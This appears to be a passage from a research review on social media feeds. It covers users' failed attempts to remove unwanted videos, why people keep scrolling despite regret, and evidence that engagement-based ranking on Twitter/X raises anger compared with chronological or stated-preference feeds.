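The theory that apps listen to conversations has the least support. A student interviewed by Türkkan and Yücel held it, and one of Li and colleagues' participants deliberately spoke loudly about topics she wanted to see. TikTok's description of the For You page lists three kinds of input: what users do in the app, information about the videos, and device and account settings. That list may be incomplete, but there are simpler explanations for why people see videos about things they have talked about. People and their friends search for the topics they discuss, and people are more likely to notice a video about something they have just discussed.

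Some people believe that platforms exploit distress on purpose, but they can't confirm this from what their feeds show them. There is good evidence that companies rank posts to hold attention and make money from it, and distressing posts can rise if they hold attention. But a formula that rewards only attention could produce the same feed as one meant to exploit distress. The published formulas contain no term that rewards distress, though a company could learn that its formula favours upsetting posts and decide to keep it. Only internal records could show whether that happened.

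### Videos that won't go away

For *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users between December 2022 and February 2023 about videos they had tried to remove from their For You pages. The unwanted material ranged from sexualised videos, weight loss and conspiracy theories to stand-up comedy and shopping.

Participants often believed that a small action, their own or someone else's, had led to the videos they saw. One man's friend borrowed his phone to look up a health problem, and videos tagged "antibiotics" stayed on his page from that day. Another participant said that a single search shaped her recommendations for the next five weeks. Some blamed having left a video looping while they were distracted. One woman started to see videos about cars after she visited her partner's page. A participant who disliked misogynistic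 videos kept seeing them in clips by people objecting to them.

Nine of the 14 people tried to remove videos by scrolling past them as fast as they could. Four focused on what they wanted, by searching for it, commenting on it or watching it again. Only one or two people used each of the other tactics, which included blocking, reporting, unfollowing and pressing "not interested", a button that was hard to find.

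Some of these tools worked as designed but didn't solve the problem. One woman who was tired of wedding videos filtered out "marriage", "engaged", "bride", "bridesmaids" and several similar words. Videos with those words disappeared, but wedding videos with other hashtags kept coming. Blocking creators also failed, because each new video on an unwanted theme came from a different creator. The man with the antibiotics videos decided not to block anyone after his wife, who makes videos herself, told him it wasn't the creators' fault.

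Vera and Ghosh use the term "algorithmic persistence" for unwanted videos that keep coming despite serious efforts to stop them. One woman kept receiving videos about young women with perfect daily routines, who rose at five, exercised for an hour and then studied medicine or went to corporate jobs. She couldn't get rid of the videos, so she deleted her account.

The interviews can't show that TikTok's software ignored these efforts, because the researchers didn't record anyone's feed. The researchers suggest an audit with test accounts next. They also recruited people by asking them to describe content they had actively tried to avoid, so someone who pressed "not interested" once and never saw the topic again would have had little reason to volunteer.

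### Training a feed by skipping, lingering or leaving

Li and colleagues interviewed 34 active users between December 2022 and April 2023, 25 of them aged 18 to 25. Many skipped a video or watched it to the end specifically so that the software would register it. Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback, which doesn't fit the usual distinction between explicit and implicit feedback.

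Twenty of the 34 participants deliberately ignored or swiped past posts to influence their feed, and 19 ran searches for the same reason. Fourteen clicked on posts to get more like them, and four deliberately lingered on posts. Twelve stopped using an app for a while or switched to another when the feed became repetitive. One wanted to "let the recommendation system cool down". Another watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, was then shown a lot of videos about AI, and stayed away until there were fewer of them.

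Leaving an app may work for a different reason than he thought. The audit by Jamie and colleagues suggests that a theme fades from a feed when the viewer doesn't linger on it, so he might have got the same result by staying on the app and watching other things.

People chose different types of feedback for different purposes. Li and colleagues counted each combination of purpose and feedback type once per participant. In 24 of the 29 cases where people wanted a more varied feed, they used indirect feedback, such as searching for something new. In 10 of the 12 cases where they wanted to get rid of inappropriate posts, they used buttons such as "not interested", "block" or "report". Some people avoided the buttons out of consideration for others. One participant thought that if many users marked a post "not interested", it might not reach the people who needed it, so she swiped past it instead.

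In this study, 21 of 34 participants had used "not interested", compared with 2 of 14 in Vera and Ghosh's. The 21 had mixed results, and several said the feed changed slowly or only in part. One suspected the platform was "testing you" by cutting back a little to see whether she noticed. Participants in Milton and colleagues' separate study in another country had a similar idea about being tested. The idea fits how recommender systems commonly try out material to learn what people like, but users would see much the same thing if old signals took time to lose their influence.

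Searches could bring unwanted recommendations, even when people only wanted information. One woman looked up exam centres and got posts about good-luck rituals for exams, which made her anxious although she didn't believe in them. Another, who had often searched for the anime series *Haikyuu!!*, kept getting recommendations for it even after she moved on to a different series and searched for that one.

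When people use intentional implicit feedback, such as skipping videos to steer their feeds, the software can't detect their intention. Li and colleagues give the example of a student who skips videos she would normally enjoy so that the app will offer her something different. Her skip looks the same as that of someone who finds the video dull. Feng and colleagues note that people in earlier studies who tried to steer their feeds this way were unsure whether it worked, and that some felt forced into it or thought it manipulative.

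Few people wanted to give up personalisation altogether. Three of Li and colleagues' participants turned it off because they worried about privacy or addiction, but all three turned it back on after finding the feed less relevant and engaging. One said he used Xiaohongshu much less while personalisation was off. People can resent the way software chooses for them and still prefer its choices to an unpersonalised feed.

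### Feeling controlled, treated unfairly and annoyed

In *Why Users Rebel Against Algorithms*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to test whether people who feel controlled by a feed are also the ones who push back, which interviews don't show. They recruited users of Chinese social media apps online in October and November 2025 and kept 565 valid responses out of 585. About half of the respondents were aged 18 to 30. Everyone rated statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

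The researchers measured two beliefs about the software. Perceived algorithmic power is the belief that it rewards, penalises and restricts people and decides what becomes visible. Perceived technicality is the belief that it tracks behaviour, infers preferences and predicts what people will do. They also asked how fair people thought the software was, how much its recommendations frustrated or irritated them, and how much they resisted the recommendations by ignoring, questioning, avoiding or getting around them.

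In the results below, a coefficient of 0.28 means that people who scored 1 SD higher on the first measure scored 0.28 SD higher on the second, with the other measures in the model held constant.

| | Lower or higher score | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived power and fairness | Lower | −0.36 |
| Perceived technicality and fairness | Lower | −0.13 |
| Perceived power and negative emotion | Higher | 0.28 |
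| Perceived technicality and negative emotion | Higher | 0.27 |
| Fairness and resistance | Lower | −0.47 |
| Negative emotion and resistance | Higher | 0.42 |

Shi and colleagues then estimated how much of the link between each belief and resistance was explained by unfairness and how much by negative emotion. For perceived power, unfairness accounted for 0.146 of the total association of 0.322 and emotion for 0.091, about three-quarters between them, which left a direct link of 0.085. For perceived technicality, unfairness accounted for 0.036 and emotion for 0.075, which left 0.124, just over half of the association, unexplained. Someone who dislikes having an app predict them may resist it without thinking it unfair or feeling especially annoyed.

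Unfairness appeared to matter more when people felt controlled, and emotion when they felt tracked, but the differences between the two routes weren't statistically significant for either belief. The smallest indirect link, from technicality through unfairness, had a confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.076, so it could be almost zero.

All the answers come from a single survey, and the researchers present the results as associations. Cause and effect could easily run the other way. Someone who has spent months pressing "not interested" and seeing no change might come to think of the software as powerful and unfair as a result. An irritable person might also give harsher answers to every question. Shi and colleagues checked for this tendency by adding a common factor to their model, which hardly improved its fit, but such a check can't rule it out.

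The questions also cover more than control over a feed. Those about rewards, penalties and visibility apply to people who post at least as much as to people who only watch. "Negative emotion" here means annoyance with recommendations, not general mood.

### How well the six breakdowns hold up

Milton and colleagues developed the entanglement framework to reinterpret their findings after the first two authors reviewed the notes from the completed workshops and noticed a pattern. The other authors discussed the result and agreed. The 21 participants, all adults with a mental illness and mostly young and college-educated, had no chance to say whether the six categories matched their experience. Categories built from a set of notes are likely to fit those notes, so the workshops provide little independent support for having these six and no others.

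The categories also overlap. The researchers use blocking as an example of both guessing and dangling, and watch time as an example of both flattening and disempowering. Another team might reasonably have sorted the same complaints into fewer or more categories.

Other samples support the complaints themselves much more strongly. Two groups, Vera and Ghosh and also Li and colleagues, finished their interviews about a year before the first workshop, and neither required participants to have a mental illness. Dangling has the broadest support because it closely resembles algorithmic persistence. Some of Li and colleagues' participants reported delayed or minimal changes, and teenagers in Winstone and colleagues' study said that "not interested", blocking and reporting worked slowly and inconsistently. Flattening matches the teenagers' complaint that arguing with a post brought more of the same.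 The exam-centre search and the five weeks of recommendations after one search resemble overloading.

"Hiding" is harder to confirm because its definition includes features that exist but people can't find. A participant who saw no way to reset a feed may have missed a setting. "Disempowering" also covers autoplay and endless scrolling, which involve control over when to stop as well as what the feed shows.

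These studies agree partly because they attracted similar people, mostly young volunteers who were willing to talk about their feeds. A survey of adults, *Emotional and Psychosocial Correlates of Problematic Social Media Use Among Adults*, found milder feelings. On a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning stronger agreement, the average response to "I feel trapped in algorithmic echo chambers" was 2.99, almost exactly the midpoint. The average was 2.10 for trying to resist the software's influence and 2.00 for concern about manipulation.

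People can also have partial control over their feeds. In focus groups for *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media*, young adults in Jamaica and the UK often felt that algorithms were watching them, but they also described trying to control their feeds by choosing what to view, follow or ignore. The American teenagers in Landesman and colleagues' study similarly followed, hid and blocked accounts to keep Instagram pleasant, and most of them seemed more bored than trapped.

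## Why do people keep scrolling when they say it makes them feel worse?

Many people who complain about their feeds keep scrolling, although they could close the app even if they can't change what it shows. A person can control what a feed shows without controlling their own use, which means deciding when to open an app, what to do there and when to stop. The reverse is also possible. Someone may have trained a feed to show only baking videos and still watch them until two in the morning, while someone else dislikes most of what appears and puts the phone down after five minutes.

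People can lose control over how long they scroll and over what the feed shows them, and losing either can weaken the other. Suppose someone opens an app to answer a friend, notices a recommended video, and stays for twenty minutes they hadn't planned. Because the ranking responds to watch time, the feed then shows them more of the videos they find hardest to stop watching.

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of more than 34,000 smartphone screenshots. About 60% of sessions drifted from their original purpose, and people felt most regret when they had strayed from their goal or when recommendations had pulled them off it. In Jamie and colleagues' audit of TikTok, test accounts that simply watched mental health videos for longer received more of them.

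### Mindless diversions and deliberate acts

In a diary study of Instagram, teenagers described losing control over their use. For *You Go Through So Many Emotions Scrolling Through Instagram*, Davis, Landesman and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans aged 13 to 17 who used the app for more than 30 minutes a day. Fifty-seven of them, two-thirds girls, completed at least four end-of-day surveys in July and August 2023. In 371 entries, they recorded what they had done on Instagram and how it made them feel.

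The researchers call scrolling without a purpose a "mindless diversion." Teenagers usually did it to fill time, relieve stress or put off a task, and it mostly cheered them up, but not for long. One 17-year-old girl compared happy posts to candy, which is great while you have it and soon forgotten. "Deliberate acts," such as messaging a friend, looking something up or posting, were more likely to leave teenagers feeling close to someone, grateful or proud.

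Teenagers who started scrolling for fun could easily end up wanting to stop but unable to. One 16-year-old girl began an entry "amused" by funny videos and ended it "addicted", because she had not been able to stop watching. Another wrote of "scrolling paralysis" and felt almost ashamed that she wasn't doing something more productive.

How people felt after scrolling depended partly on what they were avoiding. A 15-year-old girl felt guilty about watching videos when she had a Spanish project to do. In her next entry, she had finished the project and felt joyful watching videos as a reward. Teenagers who opened Instagram out of boredom often stayed bored. One said perhaps one video in ten was interesting, which left her more bored than before.

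Deliberate use could go badly too. A 16-year-old boy interested in graphic design felt inferior looking at professionals' work, and a girl recorded her videos over and over because she was self-conscious about her looks. The diaries also can't show whether messaging friends makes people feel close or whether people message more when they already feel close. The entries describe stronger emotions than Landesman and colleagues found when they surveyed teenagers minutes after opening the same app, perhaps partly because people writing at the end of the day record whatever stood out.

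### Habit and self-control

Economists describe addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that a person plans to use less but doesn't follow through. Habit alone isn't necessarily harmful, since people are glad of some habits, but it makes each lapse of self-control last longer.

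*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment that measured both. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements, and all of them installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. The group cut back by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. If today's use had no effect on tomorrow's, the difference should have vanished when the payments stopped. Six weeks later, the group was still spending 12 minutes a day less on the apps than people who had not been paid.

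Researchers tested self-control by giving a randomly chosen group a feature for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody had to use it, but 89% did, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People who always stopped when they meant to would have no reason to set limits in advance. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

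Combining these results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would spend 31% less time on the apps, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps in future. In the original paper on the experiment, *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song add that people seem to pay little attention to how habits form.

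The estimate covers time in web browsers and predates the spread of short-video feeds, which may be harder to leave. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and the feature would probably have had a smaller effect without that help. But when they adjusted the sample to match the US population, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew.

### Losing track of time

People may keep scrolling because they struggle to stop even when they know it is late, or because they are too absorbed to notice the time. An endless feed also has no last page to prompt them to consider stopping. *Can't Stop* (2026), which examines ways to interrupt scrolling, reports that people often feel disconnected from their surroundings while using such feeds and regret it afterward. It also cites evidence that short-video platforms make it harder for people to remember what they had intended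 to do.

Ahmed and colleagues followed 21 people aged 18 to 33, mostly undergraduates, for a week. After leaving a social media app, participants rated how much they regretted the session and whether they had spent less or more time than they intended, both on a scale from 1 to 7. Across 1,445 sessions, regret correlated more strongly with spending more time than intended (0.48) than with the length of the session (0.20). When the researchers put both measures into one model, the coefficient for length fell from 0.36 to 0.18, while the coefficient for exceeding the intended time barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.72.

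People also regretted sessions between midnight and 10 a.m. more than daytime ones, even after the researchers accounted for night sessions being longer. A session that cuts into someone's sleep may feel worse for the same reason that videos felt worse to the girl with an unfinished Spanish project.

These results fit absorption but don't prove it. Participants rated regret and lost time in the same survey, so someone annoyed about a session might also have judged it too long. Half of the sessions also lasted less than about a minute and a half, and the average rating for lost time was 4.19, just above the midpoint of the scale.

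*Seeing Your Mindless Face* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 84 participants in which an app periodically interrupted short videos with a live camera image of the viewer, a selfie, the viewer's name or a black screen. Reminders of themselves disrupted people's mindless viewing and helped them stop voluntarily. This suggests they had not been making a considered choice to keep watching, although seeing their own face may also have embarrassed some into stopping. The black screen was meant as a neutral comparison, but it was the version people most wanted to use, and some preferred their faint reflection in it to the camera image.

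### What people lose by leaving

Some people stay because they would lose support they can't easily replace. Milton and colleagues point out that quitting is not realistic for many people with mental illness, because stigma and scarce services make social media their best source of support. People use it to find coping strategies, information and others with the same diagnosis. Someone in that position may find the feed upsetting and still have good reason to open it. Milton and colleagues base this claim on earlier research, and their workshops did not measure what participants would lose by quitting.

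The teenagers' diaries contain examples of this kind of support. One 15-year-old girl, angry with her mother, felt encouraged after her friends gave her a pep talk in private messages. A 17-year-old saw a friend's posts hinting at self-harm, and called when the friend didn't reply to a text. The friend said she would get help. Those posts were on Instagram, and anyone who deletes the app to escape its recommended videos also loses friends' posts and messages there.

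Being away from social media can be uncomfortable even when nothing important is happening. A 17-year-old boy told Davis and colleagues that when he didn't use Instagram, he felt that something was missing and that he needed to catch up.

### The collective trap

People who stay for friends or support would be worse off if the platform disappeared. Others might be better off without it, but only if everyone else left too. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) define a product market trap as a product that people feel pressure to use because others do, although they would prefer that it didn't exist. They tested the idea in an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students.

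An earlier draft by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, describes the design in detail. Students who used TikTok or Instagram made choices in three situations, each lasting four weeks:

1. The student deactivates their account while everyone else carries on. How much would the researchers have to pay them?
2. The researchers also offer other participating students at the same university money to deactivate. How much would they have to pay this student now?
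3. All participating students deactivate, including this one. Would the student need payment for that, or give up money to make it happen?

To encourage honest answers in the first situation, the researchers told students that a computer would generate an offer and that one student at each university might receive it. Students risked missing an offer they would have liked if they asked for more than they needed, or quitting for less than it was worth to them if they asked for too little. For the other two situations, the researchers said they would go ahead only if they recruited two-thirds of students at the university.

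| Average for current users, over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others also get offers to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would prefer everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The same students therefore wanted money to leave and would pay for everyone to leave. When considering quitting alone, they compare using the app with being the only person off it, but for a campus-wide break they compare it with a campus where nobody uses it. Taken at face value, the averages imply that, compared with a campus where nobody uses Instagram, a user is $6 worse off and the only person to quit would be $53 worse off ($47 plus $6). For TikTok, the corresponding losses are $24 and $79.

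When Bursztyn and colleagues asked people who wished the platform didn't exist why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which was the main reason for 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. The gap makes sense if people use Instagram more to keep up with friends and TikTok more to watch strangers' videos.

The evidence for a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Fewer than half of Instagram users would pay for everyone to quit, and the average value they place on the app is negative only because those who would pay felt more strongly than those who wouldn't. Students who took part may also have been less attached to the apps than other users. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to give their account names. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took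 part.

The campus-wide choices also had weaker incentives, because students thought the Instagram break had about a 45% chance of going ahead. But those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so doubts about the break probably don't explain the result.

Students might also pay to have TikTok switched off for everyone because they think it harms other people, rather than because they feel trapped into using it. Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps to check whether the wording of the questions or a dislike of technology companies had produced the negative values. Students still valued the map apps when everyone would lose them. That rules out some alternative explanations, but few people worry that maps harm their friends, so moral disapproval of social media could still explain part of what students would pay.

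### How a platform can misread an impulse

A platform that aimed only to please its users could still make it harder for them to stop scrolling. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this could happen, using a model in which each person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is in front of it, while the reflective self cares about the whole visit, including what the person could be doing instead.

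They compare the problem to a party where a guest eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might take the empty bowl as a sign that the guest enjoyed the chips and refill it, when the guest was hoping the host would put it out of reach.

In the model, the impulsive self responds first after each video. If the video tempted it, the person watches another, whatever the reflective self would prefer. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. Two averages follow:

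session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

value to the reflective self = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

Here q is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self still wants more, and p, or "moreishness", is the chance that the impulsive self does. The average value of a video the person wants is v, and the value of spending that time on something else is W. The first part of each formula covers videos the person wanted, and the second covers videos they watched only because they couldn't stop.

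Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wanted video is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1. Each wanted video then adds 1, and each extra video, which is worth 0, subtracts 1.

| Feed | Videos wanted | Extra videos | Session length | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 9/10, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More worthwhile (q = 14/15, p = 0) | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| More tempting (q = 9/10, p = 5/6) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

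The more worthwhile feed and the more tempting feed both raise the session from 10 videos to 15. A platform that observes only session length would count both as improvements, even though the more tempting feed halves the value of the visit. Asking people what they want could help distinguish the two feeds, which is the reasoning behind ranking by stated preference.

If the platform keeps making the feed more tempting, the extra videos eventually outnumber the 10 that the person wanted. A visit then leaves the person worse off than not visiting, so the reflective self stops opening the app. Engagement would climb steadily and then drop to zero, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users abruptly quit. In the model, some tempting videos are also more worthwhile, so up to a point both selves can gain.

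The model assumes that people know roughly what a visit is worth to them and lose nothing by staying away. But participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues underestimated their future use, and the students studied by Bursztyn and colleagues expected to be worse off if they quit while other students stayed. Real users may therefore keep scrolling well past the point where the person in the model would quit.

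### Does continued use show that people like it?

The simplest explanation is that people enjoy scrolling. They give up time for other activities when they scroll, but they give up nothing by saying they regret it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. One example is the 31% of Gen Z respondents who told the Harris Poll that they scroll TikTok out of habit, according to Tubefilter. People may also express regret because they feel they should. Much of the guilt in the teenagers' diaries came from not being productive, and the videos had often cheered them up.

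Many users seem content. In the survey before their experiment, Allcott and colleagues found that about 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and only 19% thought their phones made their lives worse. About 90% of the students who used TikTok or Instagram wanted to be paid to give it up while others kept using it.

The incentivised studies give stronger evidence of regret than complaints do, because participants have to give up money to get a time limit or to let a whole campus take a break. An average of $4.20 for three weeks of limits is 20 cents a day, so the typical participant valued the help but was not desperate for it.

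An app can be worth having even if people sincerely regret using it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, compared with benefits of $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year from a single platform. But economists usually estimate such benefits from how much a person would need to be paid to quit while everyone else stays. If Bursztyn and colleagues are right, part of that payment compensates for being left out, and the real benefit is smaller. Both experiments also covered whole apps, so the estimates include the value of messages and friends' posts as well as recommended videos.

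Comparing what students said with what they chose when money was at stake tests more directly whether they meant their complaints. If the complaints were mostly talk, more students should have said they disliked a platform than were willing to give up money to be rid of it. That was true of Instagram, where 57% of users said they would prefer a world without it and 46% would pay for a campus-wide break. The pattern was reversed for TikTok, at 33% and 60%. The questions differ, though, since a student might welcome four weeks without TikTok on campus and still not want it to disappear for good.

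## Does ranking by engagement pick posts that make people feel worse?

A platform can't easily tell whether someone stayed on a feed because they enjoyed it or because they couldn't stop. It can measure how long they stayed and whether they came back, and companies have mostly judged their ranking by these measures. To learn how posts make people feel, researchers have to ask readers. The fullest attempt is Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter in February 2023.

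### What companies learn from their own tests

Cunningham (2023) reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that, in company experiments, users with ranked feeds consistently spend more time on the platform and are more likely to keep coming back over the long run than users with chronological feeds. Cunningham and colleagues list several such tests, in which a platform gave some users a nearly chronological feed.

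| Test | What happened to users with a nearly chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent fell 3% after 10 days and was still falling when the test ended |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent fell 20% on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent fell 10% on average over three months |
| Twitter, a group kept on such a feed since 2016 | They saw about 38% fewer tweets a day |

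Outside researchers found a similar pattern on X in 2023, when switching people from a chronological feed to a ranked one raised their engagement, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

The effect of a ranking change on use can reverse over time. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer ranking penalties for clickbait and similar posts. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time dropped by 0.5% in three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. People with long experience of working at and studying large platforms argue in Lawfare that companies don't rank on engagement alone, because they need people to find the service worth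 returning to.

People can keep returning to an app without feeling good on it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

### Two Twitter feeds, rated tweet by tweet

Milli and colleagues, who published the final version of their audit in 2025, reasoned that platforms choose ranking systems that bring users back. They therefore predicted that tweets from the engagement-based feed would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious than tweets from the chronological one. This was the only one of their five main predictions that turned out wrong.

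The 806 participants completed 1,730 questionnaires, because each person could take part up to four times. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets in one feed also appeared in the other. Participants rated each feeling for each tweet on a five-point scale from "not at all" (0 in the table) to "extremely" (4).

| How readers felt | Chronological feed | Engagement feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 SD |
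| Anxious | 0.35 | 0.40 | +0.12 SD |
| Sad | 0.32 | 0.36 | +0.09 SD |
| Happy | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 SD |
| Angry, political tweets only | 1.04 | 1.19 | +0.37 SD |

People felt more of every emotion measured on the engagement feed than on the chronological feed, and anger rose most. The changes are small in the original units. Across ten tweets, the anger scores add up to about 3 points on the chronological feed and 4 on the engagement feed, as if one tweet in ten had made the reader "slightly" angry instead of "not at all". Happiness rose by almost as many points, but its increase is less than half as large in standard deviations because people's happiness scores varied more to begin with.

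On both feeds, political tweets made readers about three times as angry as tweets in general. Political tweets in the engagement feed made readers angrier than those in the chronological feed, but not sadder, more anxious or less happy.

Participants also judged how each tweet's author was feeling. Authors in the engagement feed seemed much angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD in political tweets, so readers appear to have shared only part of that anger. Authors seemed no happier, yet readers felt happier. The YouTube Shorts audits judged feeds by the tone of their posts. Doing the same here would have overestimated readers' anger and missed their greater happiness.

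Milli and colleagues asked participants whether, when using Twitter, they wanted "to be shown tweets like" the one they were rating. A "yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. The engagement feed averaged 0.53 and the chronological feed 0.51, a difference of 0.06 SD. Participants wanted the engagement feed's political tweets somewhat less than the chronological feed's, with averages of 0.47 and 0.52, a difference of −0.18 SD. All four averages are about halfway between "indifferent" and "yes", so participants were broadly content with both feeds.

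The extra anger can't come just from people following angry accounts, since the chronological feed includes those accounts too. It could come from the ranking or from strangers' tweets. Milli and colleagues note that a second audit from early 2023, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, also found more emotional tweets in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the users Twitter kept on a nearly chronological feed saw a rate of "marginally abusive" tweets about 8% higher than other users did. This may be because Twitter's ranked feed used signals of a post's quality as well as engagement. So the ranked feed could contain fewer abusive tweets and still contain more that made people angry.

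### Ranking by what people say they want

Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preferences, or what people's behaviour suggests they want. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preferences, or what people say they want. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, sorted them by whether the person wanted to see more such tweets, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random.

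Suppose someone says "yes" to 12 of 20 tweets, "indifferent" to 6 and "no" to 2. Their average would be 0.5, close to the real averages. The new feed would be a random ten of the 12 tweets they wanted, so this ranking works mostly by dropping tweets that people don't particularly want.

The simulated feed made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the engagement feed did. It was also less partisan and contained less hostility towards political opponents. But nearly all of that improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds, and readers' feelings about each side did not differ between the feeds.

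Milli and colleagues then changed how they broke ties, putting tweets without hostility first. This version greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more tweets from their own side.

The simulation used each person's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to rely mostly on weak predictions of them. Participants also used the same questionnaire to report how a tweet made them feel and whether they wanted more like it. A tweet that annoyed someone would probably get a "no", so some of the improvement in feelings comes from the method itself. But a platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, including civil ones from political opponents.

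Asking about one post at a time also misses what people want from a feed as a whole. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* considered the balance and diversity of the entire feed. Someone might say "yes" to each of ten tweets from their own side and still not want a feed made up only of those. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose which values their feed should promote, and the resulting order had no correlation with the order in their engagement feeds.

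### Posts that people argue with

Engagement-based ranking could favour unwelcome posts because people respond to things they object to. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for this effect among 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and a language model labelled the values each post in their feeds expressed. The researchers analysed only posts from accounts the participants followed.

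People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The average rank correlation between a person's values and those in the posts available from these accounts was 0.30. The ranking then tended to promote posts that matched their values less well. The correlation between a person's values and the values the ranking promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a repeat of the study, the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

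People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies were almost uncorrelated with those values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). X's 2023 formula weighted replies far more heavily than likes, so people who argued with posts they disliked could have been shown more of them, as participants in Milton and colleagues' workshops suspected.

The evidence from replies is limited. Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, but only 6.8% of these, or about 65, were replies. They say other researchers still need to test whether replies cause the mismatch. They also measured values, not feelings, and a post can clash with a person's values without upsetting them.

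Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supports the explanation, though. Responding to the study in August 2026, he said that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that the company knew angry replies brought more of it. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Bier said that X had changed the formula the month before to favour replies to friends, and that this had cut such content by an order of magnitude. X had not formally responded to the study.

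Engagement goes with other emotions as well as anger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis of Mexican news articles on Facebook in which an increase of two standard deviations in "angry" reactions went with 21% more reshares. Articles with more "love", "sad" and "wow" reactions were also reshared more, by at least 10%. That fits the Twitter audit, where happiness rose along with the three unpleasant feelings.

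A company that wanted a calmer feed might have to accept that people would use it less. In a randomised test on X, people whose feeds contained fewer hostile political posts spent less time on the platform and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

### Mood during an ordinary day on Twitter

*Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht, 2024) is an experience-sampling study of ordinary Twitter use. Between March and June 2021, 252 American users answered surveys on their phones five times a day for a week, completing 6,218 in all. Each survey asked whether they had used Twitter in the past 30 minutes and how strongly they had felt various emotions in that time.

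The researchers subtracted the average of four unpleasant feelings (negative, sad, afraid and angry) from the average of two pleasant ones (positive and joyful). They call the result well-being, but it measures momentary mood. They compared each person's answers just after using Twitter with that person's answers at other times, adjusting for how the person had felt in the previous survey. The last column gives the range that, according to their model, has a 95% chance of containing the true difference.

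| Feeling | Difference when the person had just used Twitter | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | −0.10 SD | −0.15 to −0.04 |
| Outrage (anger, disgust and repulsion) | +0.19 SD | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Boredom | +0.22 SD | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Sense of belonging | +0.11 SD | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Anxiety | +0.02 SD | −0.03 to 0.08 |

For comparison, having talked to someone in person in the past half hour was associated with a mood 0.15 SD better, and the drop in mood associated with Twitter was two-thirds as large. These SDs are based on the spread of moods over a week, so the 0.19 SD for outrage isn't comparable to the 0.27 SD for anger in the audit.

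How people felt varied with what they did on Twitter. They reported scrolling the feed in 74% of the surveys that followed Twitter use, and scrolling was associated with a mood 0.08 SD worse. Replying to other people's tweets was associated with a sense of belonging 0.23 SD stronger. Replies may therefore both lead the ranking to show people posts they object to and help make Twitter feel like a community.

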